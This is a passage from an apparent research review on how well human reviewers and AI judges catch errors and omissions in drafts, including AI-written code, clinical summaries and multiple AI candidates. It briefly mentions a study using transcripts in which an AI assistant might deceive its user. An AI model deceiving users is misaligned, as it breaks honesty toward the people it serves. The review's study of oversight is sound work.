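Detection rates also vary widely around the average. According to Panko's later review, people found 60% of errors on average across nine spreadsheet experiments, and a single inspector of program code typically finds 20% to 40%. In a 2004 study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity, and none of them found all 14. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest, half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors.

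### Flaws in a scientific argument

Reviewers for scientific journals look for errors that don't show in the wording. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in it. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. Short training courses made little difference. Reviewers most often found a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

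Reviewers may not report every error they notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in another *BMJ* test, with eight planted errors, recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if they wanted. Such a reviewer would score low in an experiment that counts reported errors, despite correctly judging the paper unpublishable.

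A reviewer needs to notice only one serious error to discard a candidate. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of nine major errors, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will notice at least one with probability 1 − 0.71⁹, or 95%. If the paper has only one such error, the probability is 29%. A person choosing among drafts should therefore be fairly good at rejecting a draft with many serious errors, and much worse at rejecting a draft with only one. As AI systems improve, more of their faulty outputs are likely to have only one.

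AI reviewers now have higher scores on a similar task. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, so pooling helped, as it did with Panko's students. The 71% is not directly comparable with the *BMJ*'s 29%, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, which a system can easily produce by criticising everything.

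### Checking AI-written work

The most direct recent evidence on AI-written work comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it in.

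Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 75% for a task about reconciling charges on a bill and 8% for the hardest task. The count includes only defects that participants fixed. Some saw evidence of a defect but misread it, so the share who noticed something may have been a little higher. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

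Programmers with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who did not. That fits the assumption that careful reading catches more errors, but finding a defect also creates work, which may account for part of the extra time.

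Participants readily identified the faulty code when the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after such a warning. They planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 programming students, who learned from failed tests that something was wrong. The students often repaired these bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than after failures caused by their own unclear prompts. However, a high repair rate after a warning does not show how many faulty candidates people would pass without one.

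Like Galletta's spreadsheet formats, a clearer display of AI agents' work did not meaningfully improve reviewers' accuracy in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). People who checked the agents' step-by-step records missed small but consequential errors. The new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, did make them faster at finding errors and more confident in their decisions.

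Most of these experiments don't report false alarms, which makes their detection rates hard to interpret, because a reviewer who objects to everything detects every error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both rates. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten dimensions, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that some scores were altered. The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and disputed 10% of the sound scores. They caught 51% of the errors that overpraised a video and 40% of those that were too harsh, but only nine errors were overpraise, so the difference may be due to chance.

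These were favourable conditions, because the raters had already watched the video and formed their own opinion. If a reviewer with the same two rates reads drafts of which 20% contain an error, only 52% of the drafts the reviewer flags will contain one, as will 13.5% of the drafts the reviewer doesn't flag. Selection by such a reviewer could not bring the error rate below 13.5%, however many candidates the AI system wrote.

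The raters' degrees of agreement contained more information than their verdicts. When every planted error is paired with every sound score, the planted error has the lower agreement in 77% of pairs, counting ties as half. At the rates above, the raters' verdicts would be right 67% of the time on an equal mix of wrong and sound scores. This hints that people could reject the worse of two outputs more reliably than they can judge either one alone, much as Landesberg's AI judge gained from comparing answers in pairs. But nobody in the experiment compared two outputs, and the paired scores concerned different questions about different videos.

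### What a careful reader of one draft catches

The detection rates give only a rough ranking because the reviewers, the time they had and the ways of counting differed. Gaps of a few percentage points aren't meaningful.

| Wrong content | Who looked for it | Detection rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong detail about a picture seen seconds earlier | 27 people, mostly students | about 88% | Zhu and colleagues |
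| Two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Readers of single sentences | about 86% | Huang and Staub |
| A simple spelling error | Proofreaders | 81% | Panko (2016) |
| A more complex spelling error | Proofreaders | 66% | Panko (2016) |
| An error in a spreadsheet | Students | about 50% to 63% | Galletta and colleagues; Panko (1999) |
| An AI rating moved by two or more points | 12 people with teaching experience | 44% | Dong and colleagues |
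| A defect in AI-written code that passes the checks | 36 programmers | 39% (resolved) | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| A major flaw in a study's methods | 607 journal reviewers | 29% to 33% | Schroter and colleagues |

The highest detection rate shows how much reviewers depend on having the truth available. Zhu and colleagues' participants could not look at the picture while they read, but they had just seen it for six seconds, and each sentence made a simple claim about it. Even so, they must have rejected about a fifth of the correct sentences, since they judged 84% of all the sentences correctly and half contained no error.

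A careful reader of one draft will usually catch garbled wording and simple facts that contradict something fresh in memory, but will usually miss a plausible statement whose error shows only when the reader does a calculation, considers an unusual case or thinks about how the work was done. A clinician who raised a patient's ramipril to 5 mg ten minutes ago will probably notice "10 mg" in the summary, but may miss it at the end of the day, after twenty other patients. If the draft schedules the blood test that should follow a dose increase for six months later, when it is normally due within a week or two, the clinician has to think about the plan itself to notice the error.

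## Missing content that reviewers find or miss

A reviewer who reads every line of a draft medical summary will at least read any wrong dose it contains, but will notice a missing allergy only if they expect the summary to mention allergies and see that it doesn't. Finding omissions therefore requires a list of what the summary should contain, and that list has to come from outside the draft.

Williams concludes that reading an AI-written brief cannot, even in principle, tell a lawyer whether it leaves out a controlling precedent, because finding out requires redoing the research the AI was supposed to do. Williams contrasts this with an older use of software in litigation, which sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Lawyers can work out what share of the relevant documents the software found because the set is fixed, but nobody can calculate the same share for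 everything a brief might have cited.

The argument shows that reviewers need to know from another source what a draft should contain, but they may already know. A doctor who has read thousands of visit summaries expects to see allergies in them, and a clinician who was in the room may remember what the patient said. The fairest way to test whether people miss omissions more often than wrong content is to plant both kinds of error in the same material, and experiments that do this have had mixed results.

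### Gaps that show on the page

Readers can use grammar as a rough checklist for missing words. In one eye-tracking experiment, 51 students read single sentences and were asked after some of them whether anything had been wrong. They noticed a repeated noun, as in "off the swing swing", 90.2% of the time, a missing "the", as in "jumped off swing", 67.5% of the time, and a repeated "the" 45.8% of the time. They wrongly reported an error in 3.1% of the correct sentences.

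So the omission was harder to notice than one kind of addition and easier than another. Students missed the repeated "the" about a third of the time even when their eyes had landed on both copies, perhaps because they unconsciously corrected the sentence. This counts against the idea that added content is easy to catch because it is visible.

A missing "the" is about the easiest omission to notice, though. English grammar requires a word there, so any speaker can tell that "jumped off swing" is wrong. A visit summary that leaves out penicillin can still be perfectly grammatical. The students also knew they would be asked about errors, which probably made them more alert than ordinary readers.

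Radiology reports can also contain clues that something is missing. The findings section describes the images, and the impression gives the conclusion. If the impression ignores an abnormality described in the findings, a reader can notice the gap without seeing the images. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese emergency reports and asked 12 radiologists to look for them. The test set had 100 reports and 64 errors.

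Residents, who are still in training, found 51.6% and 53.1% of all errors in the two results given, but only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. They also found just 33% of a mixed group of errors that included wrong dates and units, so omissions weren't clearly the hardest category. Senior and attending radiologists found 68.8% to 93.8% of all errors.

Unlike the missing allergy, these omissions left false statements on the page for the residents to catch. One report says "fracture" where it should say "no fracture", so the missing word creates a commission error. In another, the findings describe thickened sinus linings but the impression calls the study normal. The residents still missed at least half of the critical omissions.

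### Gaps that the reviewer has to know about

Readers can find most omissions in a summary only by comparing it with the source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians, all co-authors, carry out 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary, and then edited it. In the 38 unassisted reviews, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%.

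The average comes from only three readers, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. It also depends on what counts as an omission. GPT-5 had labelled the omissions in advance, using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered. The clinicians did not highlight half of the labelled sentences. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15.2% of their highlights matched a labelled omission. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about importance.

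In the other 37 reviews, software flagged sentences that the summary had probably left out. The flags and the clinicians' highlights together covered 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer, at about 11 minutes each. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. But the flags did not visibly improve the final summaries. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags.

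Reviewers sometimes need professional knowledge to know what a draft should contain. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them before sending. Four drafts had serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message describing a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

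For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the experiment for clinicians. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, so for each draft at least a fifth edited the text but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore not much better evidence of a careful check than an unedited one.

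Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that physicians in an experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. For example, five physicians caught a missing warning about ketoacidosis. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that people, unlike AI judges, don't find omissions especially hard to catch.

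Four drafts are limited evidence for this. The rates for both kinds of error were low, and a similar result could easily come from which errors were chosen. The ketoacidosis draft also contained a clue, because its advice about stomach viruses was wrong for this child. A physician who judged the advice wrong would have found the missing warning too. A visit summary that omits an allergy but is otherwise correct offers no such clue, and the experiment doesn't show how often physicians would notice the omission.

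The evidence from people therefore fits the claim that they notice an omission when something, such as grammar, another section of the document or their own training, makes them expect the missing content. When that cue is weak or absent, most reviewers miss the omission. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that omissions are harder to notice.

### Deciding whether anything is missing

A summary is supposed to leave things out, so a reviewer who notices a missing fact still has to decide whether it matters. In *OmitEHR* (2026), which describes a system that searches for omissions, two clinicians separately reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71, about half of those.

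Of the 25 summaries, 24 had at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful. A reviewer told to reject any summary with a meaningful omission would have had to reject nearly all of them, so a reject option needs a narrower standard, such as a short list of facts that every summary must include.

Counts of omissions also depend on how strict the standard is. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, using AI models to propose possible errors and other model calls to try to refute them. They then had the same model review 1,295 of the proposed errors again, with the same evidence but a more lenient instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Under the strict standard, omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier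 audits by human reviewers.

Proposed omissions met the strict standard much less often than proposed cases of wrong content. Only 6.1% of the omissions met it, compared with 32.2% of the dose errors. A reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers. To confirm an omission, the reviewer has to judge that the missing fact mattered and read the whole note to make sure it doesn't appear somewhere else. In a quarter of a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the fact did appear elsewhere in the note.

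A detection rate for omissions is therefore less reliable than one for wrong doses. The 50.4% that Bedi and colleagues measured would change if someone else listed what the summaries should have contained, even if the clinicians highlighted the same sentences.

### How AI judges handle missing facts

AI judges show this contrast, though people mostly don't. Fox and colleagues measured it with clinical notes that they had checked and repaired against transcripts of the consultations. To be certain that a note lacked a particular fact, they made copies with one flaw each. In 293 pairs, the flawed copy lacked a fact that the complete note contained, and in 202 it contained a false addition or alteration. The judge read the transcript and one note at a time, and gave each note a score or a verdict.

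The measure was how often the flawed note scored below the intact version, with a tie counting as half. This equals the chance that a person who always took the higher-scoring note, and tossed a coin over ties, would pick the intact one. Across eight versions of the judge, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, and from 0.50, which is pure guessing, to 0.63 for missing facts. An AI judge of this kind would do little better than chance at choosing between two drafts that differed only in a missing allergy.

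Asking the judge directly whether anything was missing made it flag more notes without making it much more accurate. Two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly.

The study comes from Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and it recommends its own method for finding omissions. The researchers have released the test notes, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results. Fox and colleagues describe similar results from *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test outside medicine that gave language models an original document and an edited version together. Models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. On deleted text, their scores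 fell by an average of 56.9%.

*AbsenceBench* attributes the drop to how these models process text. They attend to words, and a deletion leaves no word to attend to. When the researchers put a marker at each deletion, the models recovered much of the loss. A person checking a real draft can't do this, because placing the marker requires knowing where the gap is.

The models in *AbsenceBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Fox and colleagues ran their main tests with the judge's step-by-step reasoning switched off to keep costs low. On a smaller set of notes, turning reasoning on raised one judge's score for omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, but its score for wrong content also rose, so a gap between the two remained.

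Shen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on the radiology reports, and it found all the critical omissions after seeing six worked examples. These omissions were the easier kind to find, because the reports were short and one section often contradicted the other. The result suggests that AI models, like people, can find missing content when the remaining text conflicts with the omission.

### Listing the facts before checking

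Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. First, a model listed the facts that a note should contain, about 39 per consultation, using only the transcript so that the note could not influence the list. A judge then marked each fact as present in the note or absent from it. The judge therefore answered a series of specific questions, such as whether the note records an allergy to penicillin, instead of the open question of whether anything is missing.

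The table compares versions of the method on the same 131 pairs of notes. The two notes in each pair differ by one missing fact. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the judge did | Score for omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave the note one overall score | 0.570 |
| Had a list of facts, but still gave one overall score | 0.634 |
| Gave one overall score after longer reasoning | 0.670 |
| Had a list of facts and longer reasoning, but still gave one overall score | 0.699 |
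| Marked each listed fact present or absent | 0.786 |

Giving the judge the list accounted for about a third of the gain from 0.570 to 0.786. Most of the rest came from requiring the judge to answer on every fact. Without that requirement, a judge with the list can still score the note on a general impression.

The overall score also changes little when a single fact is missing. A note that should contain 38 facts and lacks one still contains 97% of them. In this test, complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with a missing fact averaged 92.9%, so no cut-off separated them well. The researchers did better with the same answers by flagging any note that lacked a fact they had graded critical. This rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the complete ones. A cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

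Something similar probably happens when a person chooses among drafts by overall impression. A summary that gets 39 facts right but omits an allergy seems almost as good as a complete one, although the allergy may matter more than the other 39 facts together. A short list of critical items, each checked separately, would keep the correct facts from outweighing the omission. This is an inference from AI judges, since Fox and colleagues did not give their lists to human reviewers.

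The method has limits even for AI. On the full set of notes, the critical-fact rule caught 24.6% of omissions. The best method, a single long prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them, with time to reason, caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2% of complete notes. On real notes from commercial scribes, the critical-fact rule flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the audit had confirmed no error.

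Checking a list also does little to catch wrong content. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by how many listed facts each covered, this method scored 0.661 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight ordinary judges. A note can contain every listed fact and still include an invented diagnosis, so a reviewer who uses a checklist still has to read the draft for errors.

The hardest omissions to find were facts missing from their proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. A summary might leave the allergy field empty and say "avoid amoxicillin" near the end of the plan, so a doctor checking for allergies before prescribing would see an empty field. The rule about critical facts caught none of the 57 notes of this kind. In 55 of 61 cases the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might never look, so such a note can be deficient even though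 it contains the information.

### When another draft supplies the missing fact

A reviewer choosing among several drafts can use each one to check what the others leave out, which isn't possible with a single draft. If draft A mentions the penicillin allergy and draft B does not, a clinician who reads both can notice the omission without remembering the consultation.

Consumer psychologists describe a related effect called omission neglect. People who judge a product from its description tend to overlook features that the description omits, but they are more likely to notice a missing feature when a competing product's description includes it. A shopper may not think about a camera's battery life until the next camera's listing gives it. Product descriptions are much shorter than most documents, so an effect found with cameras may be weaker with two pages of clinical prose.

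None of the experiments on people described in this section showed them two drafts of the same document, so how much comparing drafts helps is unknown. The reader still has to notice what is missing. If only one draft mentions a patient's allergy, a clinician who reads that draft first must remember the allergy while reading the other. A clinician who reads it second must realise that the first draft left the allergy out, either from memory or by going back to check. Drafts with the same headings in the same order should make this easier, because an empty allergy field would appear beside a completed one. Software that marks differences between texts would be less useful, because two AI drafts can word the same facts differently throughout.

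A difference between drafts also doesn't show which draft is right. If one draft contains an invented diagnosis, as some of the scribe notes in Draper and colleagues' test did, a reader could mistake it for a fact that the correct draft left out, and choose the worse draft because it seems more complete. The reader can find the point to check by comparing drafts, but can settle it only with the recording or the clinician's memory.

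Choosing one draft can't fill every gap that comparison reveals, because each draft may lack different facts. Suppose a good summary should contain 40 facts and each draft independently omits each fact with probability 0.1, so that a draft lacks four on average. Two drafts both omit the same fact with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so on average only 0.4 of the 40 facts are missing from both. A reader who compared the drafts perfectly could therefore find almost every omission, but the chosen draft would still lack any facts that appeared only in the other.

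If that reader can only pick one of the two drafts, the chosen draft will still lack about 2.9 facts on average. The number missing from each draft has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 1.9, and the better of two drafts is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a typical one, so it lacks about one fewer fact. The best of four drafts still lacks about two, although there is almost no fact that all four omit. Copying missing facts from one draft into another would recover far more of them than choosing between drafts.

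| Facts missing from the final summary, on average | Two drafts | Four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A draft picked at random | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The most complete draft | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| The most complete draft, with every missing fact copied in from the others | 0.4 | less than 0.01 |

These figures assume that the reader notices every difference between the drafts and that all the facts matter equally. If the allergy is the only fact that matters, the reader can pick any draft that includes it, and selection works as well as copying.

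The figures also assume that the drafts leave out facts independently. If each draft still lacks four facts on average, but two of them are the same in every draft, the more complete of two drafts lacks about 3.2 facts, and copying from the other leaves 2.1 missing. Extra drafts can't bring the total below two. When every draft leaves out the penicillin allergy, the clinician has to find the omission as a reader of one draft would, from memory, the recording or a list that includes allergies.

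## Errors that differ between candidates and errors they share

A clinician comparing the three drafts of the visit summary will probably notice the ramipril dose, where one draft differs from the other two, but not the allergy that all three omit. People comparing options attend mainly to the differences between them. This helps them catch errors that only some candidates contain, but it doesn't help with errors that all the candidates share and may even distract from them.

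### How people compare options

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described objects as collections of features and similarity as the result of matching them. If X and Y are the features of two drafts x and y, their similarity is

s(x, y) = θ·f(X ∩ Y) − α·f(X − Y) − β·f(Y − X),

where X ∩ Y is what both drafts have, X − Y is what only x has, and Y − X is what only y has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. Later experiments found that people give shared features more weight when they judge how similar two things are, and distinctive features more weight when they judge how different they are or choose between them.

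The formula treats shared commission errors and shared omission errors differently. If both drafts give the same wrong date for a blood test, the date is in X ∩ Y, and a person choosing between the drafts will give it little weight. If both drafts leave out the allergy, the allergy is in neither X nor Y, so it doesn't enter the comparison.

In a psychological model of choice called cancellation and focus, a person starts from one option and matches its features with those of the other. Shared features cancel out, and the person then concentrates on what is unique to the option they started from. A clinician's choice between two draft summaries could therefore depend on which one they start from. That draft has the advantage if each has a strong point the other lacks, and the disadvantage if each has a fault of its own.

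Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, took the idea further and proposed that cancellation can make a whole set of options more or less attractive. If so, three drafts that share a serious fault but differ in their good points would look like a stronger set than three sound drafts that differ only in small blemishes. This finding about shopping may not apply to documents, because shoppers in such experiments typically compare short lists of product features, which are much easier to match than two pages of clinical prose.

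A difference between candidates is probably harder to use when the error is an omission than when it is a false statement. Consumers give more weight to attributes on which every option has a value than to attributes on which some values are missing. They also tend to interpret a missing value in a way that supports the option already ahead on the other attributes. All three drafts give a dose, so the clinician can compare 5 mg with 10 mg. If only draft C mentioned the allergy, drafts A and B would have nothing to compare with it, and a clinician who already preferred B might assume the omission was harmless.

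### What comparison makes easier

Some qualities are hard to judge without a second example. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people said what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the undamaged one. The number of entries is harder to judge alone than a torn cover because few buyers know whether 10,000 is a lot.

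A draft's level of detail, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is easier to judge by comparison. A clinician who reads one summary may not know whether it is thorough, but a fuller draft beside it shows that it is thin. Comparison can also make a visible defect count for less. A clinician might send back a summary with a garbled medication line if it came alone, but accept it beside another draft because it is more complete. Seeing both dictionaries still doesn't tell the buyer whether either one contains the word they need.

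Comparison also removes one large source of inconsistency, which is that people differ in how strict they are, and the same person is stricter on some days than on others. Suppose a reviewer's score for candidate i is

xᵢ = qᵢ + s + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is its true quality, s is the reviewer's leniency that day and eᵢ is a random slip in reading. If one reviewer compares two candidates, the difference between them is

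x₁ − x₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

and s has gone. Suppose that the better draft is better by 5 points, that random slips have a standard deviation of 5 points and that leniency has one of 10. If two different reviewers each score one draft, and the slips and leniency follow normal distributions, the better draft gets the higher score 62% of the time. If one reviewer compares them, it wins 76% of the time. Researchers on school examinations use this property in a method called comparative judgement, in which teachers say which of two essays is better and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale.

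How much comparison helps depends on where the inconsistency in scoring comes from. It helps less when one reviewer scores both drafts in one sitting, because the reviewer is about equally lenient with both. Comparison also doesn't remove random slips, which is one reason people in the memory experiment described earlier chose the same answer only 68% of the time when they repeated their choices after three days.

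Comparing two drafts removes the effect of the reviewer's leniency, but it also removes the effect of any error that both drafts share. Even consistent choices are therefore no evidence that either draft is acceptable.

People can still learn from having differences pointed out to them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 628 people recommended exercises with help from an AI system. Some read an explanation that listed all the reasons for the AI's choice. Others read one that covered only where that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The second group became better at doing the task on their own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. However, participants did not choose among drafts, and they were given an explanation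 of the difference, which a person comparing two conflicting summaries would not have.

### When candidates disagree

When two drafts disagree, the reviewer knows which line to check but not which draft is wrong. In the closest test of how people handle such conflicts in AI text, *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages written with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, with supporting details to match. Participants could not look anything up. They then answered three questions, on the main answer, a detail that went with it and a detail that was the same in every passage. Their comprehension score was the share they got right.

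On average, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as people whose passages agreed. A benefit from conflict appeared only after the researchers controlled for other influences, such as how many of the passages were correct and whether a correct one came first. The effect on comprehension was then small, at 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). It was 0.11 with two passages and not statistically significant with three.

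Conflict between the passages helped participants with the main answer and the detail that went with it, but had no significant effect on the detail that all the passages shared. Several participants wrote that the differences had made them stop and think, but this extra care did not measurably extend to the shared detail. Their attention to it did not measurably fall either, so the experiment does not support the stronger idea that differences distract people from what the candidates have in common. The experiment asked only one question about one shared detail, which is too little to settle the matter.

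Lee and colleagues also recorded what happened when a participant's own first answer differed from the AI's. For the mixed sets below, "the AI's answer" means the answer in two of the three passages.

| Passages the person read | Person's first answer | Changed to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One to three, all correct | Wrong | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| One to three, all wrong | Right | 18 of 19 (95%) |
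| Three, two of them correct | Wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Three, two of them wrong | Right | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, whether the passages were right or wrong. One dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small, and people had little besides the passages to go on. Still, disagreement seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at telling which side to believe. Some said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already thought.

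Other participants counted how many passages gave each answer. One felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". This may help explain why three passages were no better than two. Two conflicting passages leave the reader without a majority, so they have to think about the content, whereas a third always creates a majority and gives them more to read. When the researchers resampled their data to imitate AI systems of different accuracy, two passages improved comprehension over one at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, but three did not.

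Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people difficult questions on subjects such as graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The study concentrated on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. One group answered unaided. Another saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, and could choose one of them or give a different answer. On 122 of these questions, the unaided group answered 28.4% correctly, the group with suggestions 38.3%, and the model alone 37.7%.

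| | Unaided | With two suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| 76 questions the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

People who saw the suggestions gave 36 more correct answers than the unaided group, out of 366 in each group, and 24 of the 36 came from questions the model had got right. So most of the improvement came from accepting good answers. When the model's main answer was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted a suggestion. They were right 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adopting a suggestion on accuracy, because people may have rejected suggestions mainly when they already knew the answer.

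A candidate's position in the set also matters. Xu and colleagues looked at questions that participants got wrong even though one of the two suggestions was right. On some of the logic and science questions, the right answer was often the second suggestion, and the researchers think people may have anchored on the first. They did not vary the order, so they could not confirm that it had an effect. When Lee and colleagues varied the order, people were less likely to get the main answer right if a wrong passage came first.

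Both experiments used lay people recruited online, and neither asked them to pick an output for use. A clinician with a recording of the visit can check in a minute whether a dose was 5 mg or 10 mg, but Lee's participants had no way to settle their question. Xu's could search the web, but few had the training to solve the problems they were given. The results therefore apply to reviewers who can see a disagreement but can't easily resolve it, as is common when people use AI for work they don't know how to do themselves.

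### Why candidates fail together

Majority voting among candidates would work well if their errors were independent. Software engineers developed N-version programming in the 1970s and 1980s hoping that this would be true of programs. Separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, any given pair fails together once in a million runs.

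In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. On a million random tests, six versions never failed and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

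If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. In one shared mistake, programmers used the angle formed by three points to check whether they lay on a straight line, but forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. In another, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The programmers had not copied from each other, but they found the same parts of the problem hard and made the same mistakes there. Drawing programmers from two universities did not prevent this, since the shared faults the researchers examined first all appeared in versions from both.

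About half the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that ordinary testing had already removed many of the unusual mistakes and left the common ones. Selection should likewise remove errors that differ between candidates and leave the shared ones, so the better it works, the larger the proportion of remaining errors that are shared. In the earlier example, where 5% of tasks have an error that all candidates share, those tasks account for 21% of faulty outputs without selection, 30% with two candidates and a reviewer who notices half the errors, and 57% with two candidates and a perfect reviewer.

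Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Their original paper had already said the method might still be worth using. A repeat of the experiment with AI supports both points.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three,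 which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared across companies, and among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting prevented failures that only one program in a group had, but it could not prevent those 419 because at least two of the three programs contained the same error.

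### How often language models share errors

A person choosing among AI drafts usually gets them all from one model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often such answers share a mistake. Each model answered every question eight times. If n of the answers were wrong and n_a of those gave the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same is

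C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

summed over the different wrong answers. If five answers are wrong and four of them agree, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 60%.

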